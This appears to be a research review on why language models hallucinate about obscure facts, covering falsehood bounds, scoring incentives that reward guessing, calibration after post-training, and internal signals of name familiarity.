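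### A simpler condition: innovation

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model could not avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. The risk depends instead on "innovation", the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text. Unless a model only repeats true training text, it will almost certainly state some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated.

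They also worked out when the original bound guarantees nothing. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen ones. Dropping the assumption that the source is expected to produce all unseen statements equally often subtracts K(n + 1)/(δU) from the bound, which then guarantees nothing once n exceeds U/K − 1. For birthdays, U/K is about 364, so a few hundred training statements are enough to reach that point. Without the assumption, it might seem that a large enough training text could eliminate falsehoods. Restoring the assumption removes n from the formula, but the bound still guarantees nothing when δ is less than 2K/U.

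Das and Srivastava's own bound needs neither that assumption nor calibration, and it does not weaken as n grows. With probability at least 1 − δ:

falsehood rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

For birthdays at 95% confidence, the factor in brackets is about 0.94. A model that produces unseen birthday statements 20% of the time would therefore make false statements at least about 19% of the time. More training text can help only if it makes the model produce unseen statements less often.

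The result is much weaker when restated in terms of the missing mass, because the guaranteed rate of falsehoods shrinks by a factor of K + 1, where K is the number of true statements. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed rate is about 0.00002%. This version still shows that a calibrated model must state some falsehoods, but not that they will be common.

Das and Srivastava also trained very simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of output that was new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided whether a text could pass as a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual errors.

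### Why error is not inevitable

A language model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, so these theorems do not show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. That does not matter to someone who wants a correct answer.

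Abstaining is also compatible with calibration in the usual sense. A model that has not learned a person's birthday is calibrated if it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It misleads the user when it states one of those dates without mentioning the probability. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai fit this pattern. A model could avoid such errors without learning anything new by abstaining whenever its best answer had a low probability. OpenAI likewise argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

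Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to stop a base model from guessing. The later theorem already allows for text that contains such replies. A base model asked about an unfamiliar person would abstain about as often as such replies appear in similar cases in the text, and would otherwise guess a date.

The database example is narrow, though, because its designers fixed the list of questions in advance. A general assistant has to recognise for itself which questions it cannot answer, and the theorems do not establish how well a model can do that. They do imply that a model must depart from pure text prediction to avoid falsehoods, and post-training is meant to produce that change.

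### How scoring rewards guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but developers usually judge the trained model by its accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Any guess that has some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining.

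In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale, but under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than a partly false answer.

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that is right with probability p expects to score p − (1 − p)L if it answers. That is more than zero when

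p > L/(1 + L)

For a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be L = t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

In this formula, obscurity tends to lower p, the chance of being right, while high stakes raise L and with it the confidence that an answer requires. A guess with a 40% chance of being right may be worth offering on a harmless question about an obscure song, but a 95% chance may not be enough for a question about a common drug dose. If abstaining also does harm, for example because a patient goes untreated, the threshold falls to (L − c)/(1 + L), where c is the penalty for abstaining.

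Even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

The same conflict appeared when the researchers added a simple safeguard to GPT-5. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Its error rate fell from about 44% to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it abstains.

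Web search does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, as will often happen with the most obscure subjects, a guess still scores better on a test of accuracy than declining to answer.

This argument shows that common tests reward guessing, and its arithmetic is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of the error rate in current models comes from that reward. To measure this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

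### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

A model can answer wrongly even when it has learned the fact. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts but often failed to recall them. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern facts that appear once or never, because many other pages repeat what Wikipedia contains. Reasoning or a different prompt may bring out a stored fact, but a model that never learned the fact has to look it up, infer it from other facts, or abstain.

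Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for stored answers inside eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 questions from PopQA. The models failed on 72–85% of questions, meaning that their top choice for the first word or word piece was not the start of the expected answer.

The researchers then tried to read the right first token from the model's middle layers. They counted it as readable if it outscored up to eight tokens that began other answers to the same kind of question, such as the names of other directors. They could read the right token in 23–42% of failures with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, and in 27–31% with a trained probe. With a control probe trained on random labels, the rate was only 10–15%, about what chance would produce against eight rivals.

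So some failures, though probably a minority, contained evidence of the right answer. The methods also disagreed about which ones. The logit lens, the trained probe and a third method all flagged the same token as readable in only 10–16% of failures.

In a second experiment, the researchers raised the model's internal support for the first token of the right answer to the level typical of its successful answers. The model then chose that token in 83–92% of failures, whereas a random change of the same size worked at most 0.6% of the time. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the change, and failures with a readable answer were no easier to correct than the others, so the result does not show that the model had stored 83–92% of the facts. Even with the change, the model completed the full answer correctly in only 30–38% of failures.

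Common words had an advantage, but this advantage did not explain most of the errors. In 67–82% of failures, the model's average state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and this bias was linked to how often tokens appear in ordinary text. But removing the part of the state associated with word frequency corrected only 2–5% of failures.

The clearest evidence of stored facts came from questions that a model answered correctly under one prompt format and incorrectly under another, with only the layout and instructions changed. The researchers copied the model's internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through its layers. This produced the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the copied state came from a different question. In these cases, the model had the fact, and the prompt format determined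 whether the model produced it. But the researchers found only 18 to 45 such pairs of attempts per model.

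## Does a model sound less sure when the matter is obscure?

Models are often less sure about obscure matters, but their confidence usually falls by less than their accuracy, and in some tests it does not fall at all. This depends on how researchers measure confidence and whether the model has been post-trained. Base models tend to give low token probabilities to answers that turn out wrong, but post-training weakens this tendency. In the most direct test of stated confidence, models gave nearly the same numbers for popular and obscure items.

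### Token probability before and after post-training

On average, a base model's confidence in its answers is close to its actual accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions, treating answers with the same meaning as one answer. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems. These results are for whole question sets, not for the obscure questions within them separately.

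There is some evidence that token probabilities vary with obscurity. *TailNLG* (2026) found higher perplexity for little-documented entities than for well-documented ones. However, perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, not the model's confidence in an answer.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. They used 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA and the rest from TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer, and looked for wrong answers with confidence of 95% or more. By this measure, a four-token answer that just reaches 95% has a probability of about 81% as a whole.

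| Model | Wrong at 95% or more, base | Wrong at 95% or more, post-trained | Rise | Share of such answers that were wrong, base | Share of such answers that were wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14-fold | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35-fold | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16-fold | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10-fold | 3% | 11% |
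| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20-fold | 4% | 23% |

The rise looks steep partly because the base models made very few confident errors. Post-training also made the models more confident when they were right, so the last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, are a better measure of the harm. Among answers given with at least 95% confidence, about one in 25 to 40 was wrong for the base models, compared with one in 4 to 10 for the post-trained models. Still, between 84% and 95% of the post-trained models' wrong answers came with less than 95% confidence.

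Confident errors were more common on obscure questions. In the paper, post-trained models made them 2 to 2.5 times as often on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, as on TriviaQA. Within PopQA, the rate peaked among subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. That range includes both extremely obscure and moderately famous subjects, so the peak does not show whether the rate keeps rising as subjects become more obscure.

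When the post-trained Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, the first token of the right answer typically ranked sixth among the model's candidates on TriviaQA and 42nd on PopQA. Looking at the runners-up on PopQA would therefore rarely have turned up the right answer.

The exact size of the rise in confident errors is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Confident errors by Qwen3-8B rise 35-fold in the main comparison but tenfold in a test of prompt formats. Post-training lowers accuracy in the main comparison but raises it in the breakdown by question set. But every comparison between a base model and its finished post-trained version shows a large rise in confident errors, so the rise is much more certain than its exact size.

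**The chat format.** Huang and colleagues attribute most of the rise to changes in the model itself and not to the chat format that people use to talk to it. Their own figures give this only weak support. They tested three post-trained models with the chat format and then with a plain question:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain question | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
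| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |

Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the rise in confident errors for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. The comparison is also uneven because the base models were given two worked examples before each question and the post-trained models were not.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines the same question because earlier tests of post-trained models had all used the chat format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paper found that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as a user's. Some of their confidence is therefore unrelated to what they know about the subject.

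The changes that post-training makes to the model still matter, and they build up over several stages. Tülu 3 is a line of models trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and every intermediate version is public. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example conversations, to 621 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and to 852 after training with rewards for checkable answers.

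A second line of models, built on Mistral-7B, shows how much the measure depends on wording. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after the model was trained on conversations, but it had also started to answer in full sentences. This lowered its average token probability, because a sentence can be phrased in many ways. At a threshold of 80%, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model.

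### Popular answers to obscure questions

Ni and colleagues also measured token probability on questions about who directed a film, who performed a song, and which city a basketball player comes from. The films were the best-known subjects and the players the least known. Each cell below gives average confidence followed by accuracy.

| Model | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
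|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 99% / 94% | 95% / 72% | 79% / 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% / 72% | 79% / 36% | 60% / 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% / 21% | 79% / 12% | 79% / 4% |

ChatGPT and Llama 3 became less sure as their accuracy fell, but not nearly enough to match the drop. Qwen2.5-7B did not become less sure at all. The three question sets cover different kinds of fact, so they differ in more than obscurity.

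Within each set, the researchers measured how closely confidence in wrong answers followed each kind of popularity, holding the others constant. Confidence was only weakly correlated with the subject's fame, at most 0.11 for films and songs and about 0.16 for players. For films and songs, it was more strongly correlated with how often Wikipedia articles mentioned the subject together with the model's wrong answer, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66. A model might, for example, confidently name a film's producer as its director.

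Ni and colleagues conclude that models tend to give better-known names when they lack the right answer, and that they are then overconfident in those names. The evidence for these two claims comes from different questions. When the open models got a birthplace wrong, the city they named was better known than the right one 69–79% of the time, but their confidence had almost no relation to how well known the city was. Naming a big city is also a sensible guess, since more players come from big cities.

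When the open models named the wrong director for a film, they were more confident if that director was better known. However, their errors tended only weakly toward better-known directors. The wrong director was better known than the right one in 48–64% of errors, compared with about half if fame had no effect on the choice. ChatGPT's wrong directors were typically more obscure than the right ones, with a median of 5 Wikipedia language links compared with 21.

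One multiple-choice study seems to show the opposite, that models are most overconfident about famous things. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, 2026) gave 22 open models four-option questions. They scored each option's popularity from 0 to 1 by Wikipedia page views and grouped the results by the option the model chose. On one set of questions, average confidence was nearly the same for little-known choices (53%) and very popular ones (52%), but accuracy was 46% for the little-known choices and 3.5% for the very popular ones.

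The results are compatible because a question about an obscure subject can get a famous answer. If a model wrongly names Steven Spielberg as the director of a forgotten film, this counts as an error about something obscure when errors are grouped by subject, but about something popular when they are grouped by answer. Abdallah and colleagues grouped by answer, so their results do not show that models are more reliable on obscure subjects.

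The design of the questions also produced much of the collapse in accuracy. In the version behind these figures, called the "popular trap", all three wrong options were better known than the right one, so a very popular choice could hardly ever be right. On average, the open models were about as accurate with the trap (43.8%) as with random wrong options (42.5%). But the trap lowered the accuracy of some stronger commercial models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell from 65.1% to 58.7%.

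The open models were about as sure of a group of choices that was almost always wrong as of a group that was right nearly half the time. When every named option was wrong, they chose the correct answer, "None of the above", only 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

### Stated confidence

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tested stated confidence on larger models: Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received a user's 30 most recent choices from a catalogue of films, toys or local businesses, then recommended ten more items and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The test covered about 300 users per catalogue, and a recommendation counted as correct if the item existed in the catalogue.

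Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 for every model and catalogue, while the share of recommended items that existed ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models were underconfident about films, which they nearly always got right, and overconfident about toys, many of which are obscure.

To study obscurity within a catalogue, Ravikumar divided users by the popularity of one other item they had chosen, which the model had not seen. Among toy buyers, 52% of the items Mistral Large recommended existed when the buyer's unseen item was popular, compared with 28% when it was obscure. For Claude, the shares were 50% and 40%. Average confidence was essentially the same in both groups. This is strong evidence that stated confidence can stay level when accuracy falls sharply, although the split reflects users' tastes rather than the popularity of the recommended items.

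Ravikumar suggests that the models may have rated how well an item suited the user rather than how likely it was to exist. Their stated confidence also depended heavily on the prompt. A prompt that focused on the catalogue raised Llama's average confidence on local businesses from 75 to 86 and lowered Claude's from 67 to 53, although both models recommended more real businesses with that prompt.

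Checking whether a recommended item exists is difficult. In a sample of toy recommendations, a common method of approximate text matching found 94% in the catalogue, while a human reader found 49%. Ravikumar instead used a language model as the judge. The share of toys it found in the catalogue was within about one percentage point of the human's, but it misjudged 22% of individual items.

On questions of fact, stated confidence tends to be too high. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, note that in the original SimpleQA tests it exceeded accuracy for every model. It is also a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several measures on PopQA:

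| Measure | AUROC, ordinary post-trained models | AUROC, reasoning models | ECE, ordinary post-trained models | ECE, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the other measure, although neither was close to the models' actual accuracy. These figures cover all of PopQA, so they do not show how either measure performs on the dataset's most obscure questions.

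How sure a model seems also depends heavily on how it expresses its confidence. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the text rules out only one of them, so it could be in either of the other two. On puzzles like this, the model used words of certainty such as "is" in 14% of cases. When it could reply "I don't know", it still gave a definite answer in 27%. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80%.

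The ratings were also the hardest to correct. Strengthening 20 internal features associated with uncertainty turned 30 of 82 definite answers into "I don't know", but changed only 1 of 241 ratings of 5. The study tested one small model on puzzles that involve no obscure facts, so it is evidence that numeric ratings are weak, but not evidence about the effect of obscurity.

### Agreement among repeated answers

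If a model is guessing, asking it again may produce a different answer. Repeating the question works poorly for detecting the most confident errors. Huang and colleagues took questions that post-trained models had answered wrongly with at least 95% confidence and drew ten new answers to each, with moderate randomness. In 68.4% of cases, the models kept giving the same wrong name. For Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, the right name appeared in at most about 7% of the new answers.

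The researchers also scored how much a model's repeated answers to the same question varied in meaning. This score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models, but only 0.51, about chance, in post-trained models.

Part of this failure follows from how the researchers chose the errors. A model will usually give the same answer again if that answer has very high token probability, so repeating the question adds little information. The result does not mean that repeating the question fails on errors in general.

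Across all the wrong answers that Ni and colleagues studied, confidence averaged 32% when they measured it by agreement and 77% when they measured it by token probability. Agreement was therefore much less overconfident, but it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the best cut-off for each, both measures sorted about 77% of answers correctly.

Repetition also catches many errors in a much stronger model. Kalai and colleagues added a two-answer safeguard to GPT-5, and the errors that remained were those the model made the same way twice.

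### Remedies

**Changing how the model answers.** Huang and colleagues tried five methods that leave the model itself unchanged:

- telling it to abstain when unsure
- asking it to review its answer
- comparing several answers
- contrasting the predictions of its middle and final layers
- rejecting answers when its token probabilities were too spread out

When each method had to keep at least 97% of the confident answers that were right, none removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors.

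The rule explains some of this poor result. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" if it was unsure, it avoided 75% of its confident errors but lost 35% of its confident right answers. Given its usual mix of right and wrong answers, it would lose about 1.35 right answers for each error avoided. That trade is bad for trivia but may be good for a high-stakes query. The same instruction removed only 5–8% of confident errors in Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

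Asking a model to review its answers could do more harm than good. One Tülu 3 model withdrew nearly all its confident errors, but it kept only 1.9% of its right answers.

Direct preference optimization, a common post-training method, shows the model pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. This effect weakens as the gap between the two probabilities grows, but it never reaches zero. A model that lacks the facts behind either answer can therefore keep improving its training score just by becoming more confident.

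Huang and colleagues put a cap on the gap:

cap = 3.8 × e^(−H / ln V)

H is the entropy of the original model's probability distribution over the first token, which measures how spread out that distribution is, and V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The cap is 3.8 when the original model puts all its probability on one token and falls to 1.4 when it gives every token the same probability.

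After one pass through the training pairs, Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors with standard training and 1,591 with the cap. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with standard training and 1,559 with the cap, a reduction of 35.3%. Accuracy was 43.8% with standard training and 47.6% with the cap. However, the starting model had already been post-trained and made 1,615 confident errors before this training began. The cap mostly prevented further harm from repeated training and did not bring the count close to the base model's low level.

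To correct a model's confidence after it answers, Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether the answer was right, using the answer's token probability and the popularity of the subject and the answer. On average, confidence in wrong answers fell from 77% to 25%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

Nearly all the improvement in ECE came from learning that the original probabilities were too high, since the same kind of network reached an ECE of 0.052 without any popularity data. Popularity data helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. With all the popularity data, the share of answers correctly sorted as right or wrong rose from 77.1% to 83.7%.

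The gain was large for films (from 82% to 91%) and small for birthplaces (from 69% to 72%). When the models had to estimate popularity themselves, the overall share was only 79.0%. The method is likely to help least with subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, because the network would have no useful counts for them.

Abdallah and colleagues used popularity more directly, by lowering the probability of popular options. This raised accuracy by 32 percentage points in the popular trap, but always choosing the least-known option would score 100% there. When the wrong options were random, the gain was 7 points.

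Ravikumar discarded the recommendations in which models stated the least confidence. Across 48 tests, the share of non-existent items fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 of the tests.

### Larger models

Most of the evidence on token probability comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the effect of size is unclear. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, stated confidence ranked answers about ultra-rare diseases barely better than chance for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (AUROC 0.51–0.57), but ranked them well at 14 billion (0.78) and 32 billion (0.91).

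Other results show no such improvement. Huang and colleagues counted a higher number of confident errors from the post-trained Qwen3-14B than from Qwen3-8B. Ni and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models had just as much extra confidence as smaller ones in wrong answers that often appear alongside the subject. The recommender audit used the largest models of all, and their stated confidence still hardly changed with obscurity.

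Post-training harmed calibration in at least one large commercial model, according to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites. It is less clear whether confident errors about obscure subjects increase as much in the strongest models as in small ones. As Abdallah and colleagues point out, most commercial services do not give access to token probabilities, so outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison.

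## Does a model register internally that a name is unfamiliar?

In most models that researchers have examined, internal activity differs between names that were common in the training data and names that were rare or absent. Researchers can detect this difference before the model begins its answer. But a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact that a question asks for. Internal signals separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones much better than they separate right answers from wrong ones.

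### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In the Polish models described below, the list has 1,536 to 4,096 numbers at each layer. A single number rarely means much, but a weighted combination of them might, for example, be high for French text and low for everything else. Researchers call such a combination a direction.

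A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. Given a model's activations for some famous names and some invented ones, it learns the direction that best separates the two groups. Researchers then test it on other names. A good score shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary:

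activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant

Each d is a direction and each a is its strength, which is zero for nearly all directions on any given token. Because only a few directions can be active at once, many of them match a recognisable concept. Researchers can also test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour by strengthening it artificially.

### Directions for known and unknown names

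Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions for familiar and unfamiliar names, and much of the later work builds on theirs. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.
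2. For every direction, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names.
3. They took the difference between these two shares as the direction's score, separately for players, films, cities and songs.
4. They chose the direction whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so a direction that worked only for films could not win.

The best directions were in the middle layers. The unknown-name direction was active on altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". It was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

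The researchers then asked the post-trained 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. Without any intervention, it declined to answer some of them. It declined nearly all of them when the researchers strengthened the unknown-name direction, and far fewer when they removed that direction from the model's weights. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but it invented an answer after this change.

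The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The artificial boost was also about twice the size of the model's normal activations, so it shows only that the direction can control refusal. Removing the direction reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model relies on it in normal use.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, yet the directions affected refusals in the post-trained model. Post-training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing signal. The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the end of the question. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made these heads take less information from the name.

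Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. A circuit that is on by default makes the model reply that it has too little information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features (directions, in the terms used above), which suppress this circuit, and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" does not activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features themselves, the model quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

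The same thing can happen without interference. Anthropic found that the model sometimes recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The known-entity features may then suppress the default refusal, and the model makes up an answer. It is unclear how many hallucinations arise this way, because the method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

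### Famous, obscure and invented Polish names

An invented name may look odd as well as unfamiliar, so a fair test also needs obscure names that are real. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested both kinds on four Polish-language models from the Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), the study used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Each prompt asked for one sentence saying who the person was or what the city was. Brzezinka read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began.

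One method was an ordinary probe. The other needed no labels and measured how concentrated the activity was among the neurons of a layer. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, that neuron's share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

and the concentration is the sum of the squared shares, Σ pᵢ². This equals 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons share it equally. Brzezinka's hypothesis was that familiar names would produce more concentrated activity. A second version used the entropy of the same shares, and the study reported whichever version worked better. The results for athletes, across the four models, were:

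| Groups compared | AUROC, concentration | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented names | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous and obscure real names | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure real and invented names | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Famous names with right and wrong answers | 0.68–0.78 | 0.58–0.93 |

The second row is the strongest evidence that the signal reflects familiarity, since every name in it is real. In the third row, the signal also differed somewhat between invented names and obscure real ones, perhaps because of their spelling or because the models were slightly familiar with the real names. That difference is too weak to show reliably whether an unfamiliar person exists.

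These figures come from the best layer in each model, which inflates them. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and searched for the best layer again, the highest-scoring 5% of shuffles still reached 0.70–0.74. The real scores for famous and invented names were far higher, and they were still 0.93–0.99 when Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half.

The signal was similar for all four kinds of name. Probes trained on one kind and tested on another averaged 0.92–0.99, depending on the model. A few scores fell as low as 0.64, all involving cities, for which the question began with "what is" instead of "who is". When the wording was the same for both, a probe trained on writers scored almost 1.00 on cities. A probe can therefore fail because the phrasing changed, even when the signal is general.

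Brzezinka repeated the test on two Gemma 4 models, which do not specialise in Polish. Their signal was weaker, especially for athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland. One model gave fully correct answers about only 3 of the 42 famous athletes, and the other about only 7. The signal seems to reflect what a particular model has learned, and a name famous in one country may be unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on text from elsewhere.

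### A familiar name with an unfamiliar fact

Even the smallest Bielik model's activations separated famous athletes from unfamiliar ones almost perfectly, but its answers about the famous ones were poor. Small models typically identified the person correctly and then invented an achievement. For example, they could credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. GPT-4 made the same kind of error about the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford.

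Brzezinka had each model describe each of 42 famous athletes five times and counted the athletes for whom all five answers were correct. Under a strict judge, which could also mark an answer wrong for being cut off, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19, in order of model size from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Under a more lenient judge, they were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Reliability rose steeply with size, while the familiarity signal was near its maximum even in the smallest model. But famous and invented names are easy to separate, so the test could not show whether larger models are better at recognising moderately known names.

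The last row of the table shows how poorly the same methods predicted errors about famous athletes. It includes only comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group. With shuffled labels, the probe could score 0.67–0.82 on these small groups, so many of the results are hard to distinguish from chance. The highest score, 0.93 for the largest model, is based on only nine athletes about whom the model made errors.

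Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a direction that predicts wrong answers, using questions that an earlier Gemma model had answered rather than declined. The best direction was active on text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far below the scores for familiarity.

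Agreement among the five answers separated famous athletes from invented ones less well than the activations did, with an AUROC of 0.71–0.83, but it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, reaching 0.78–0.87 in the three larger models. The comparison of right and wrong answers covered all 126 athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, so some of that score comes from detecting unfamiliar names, and agreement might work less well on famous names alone.

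Familiarity also doesn't indicate how much harm a wrong answer could do. A check for unfamiliar names would flag a harmless question about a forgotten song but miss one about the maximum dose of paracetamol.

### Predicting whether a model knows a particular fact

Aijaz and colleagues came closer to testing knowledge, because they labelled facts instead of names. For each of three models, they took 5,000 questions from their Arabic Wikipedia test, in Arabic and English. Half were questions the model usually answered correctly, and half were questions it had failed on all eight attempts. They passed each question through the model once and trained a probe on the activations just before the answer.

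| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 0.923 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.890 |

Simple properties of the questions did not explain these scores. Question length alone scored at most 0.58 and page views at most 0.60. Matching the lengths of known and unknown questions lowered the largest model's score to 0.83, so length may have contributed a little.

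The score fell as the models got larger, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that the knowledge stored in a larger model is harder to read with a simple classifier. Another possible explanation is that the larger model's known facts included more obscure ones, which would look more like the unknown facts.

The task was easier than a real one because it left out facts that a model gets right only some of the time. The questions also covered many subjects, so the probe may have partly detected unfamiliar subjects rather than missing facts. The low score for page views does not rule this out, since page views are a poor measure of familiarity among obscure subjects. A stricter test would compare facts the model knows about a person with facts it does not know about the same person. Neither this study nor the Polish one made that comparison.

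The alternative to a probe is to have the model answer each question several times and mark the answers, but Aijaz and colleagues found that a single answer was enough to identify most unknown facts. When that answer was wrong, the fact was unknown by the eight-answer standard 91–97% of the time, whereas labelling every fact unknown would have been right 71–88% of the time.

A single answer was much less informative about the other facts, which a model got right at least some of the time. For these, the label based on one answer matched the full label only 57–79% of the time. Four answers raised the match to 88–94%.

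A developer can therefore save a lot of computing by drawing extra answers only where they are needed. The researchers estimated the cost of labelling all 791,060 facts in both languages for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, on a machine with eight high-end GPUs:

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| Eight answers to every question | 39 |
| One answer to every question, and more unless the fact appears unknown | 7 |
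| Probe on every question, then four answers unless the fact appears unknown | 3 |

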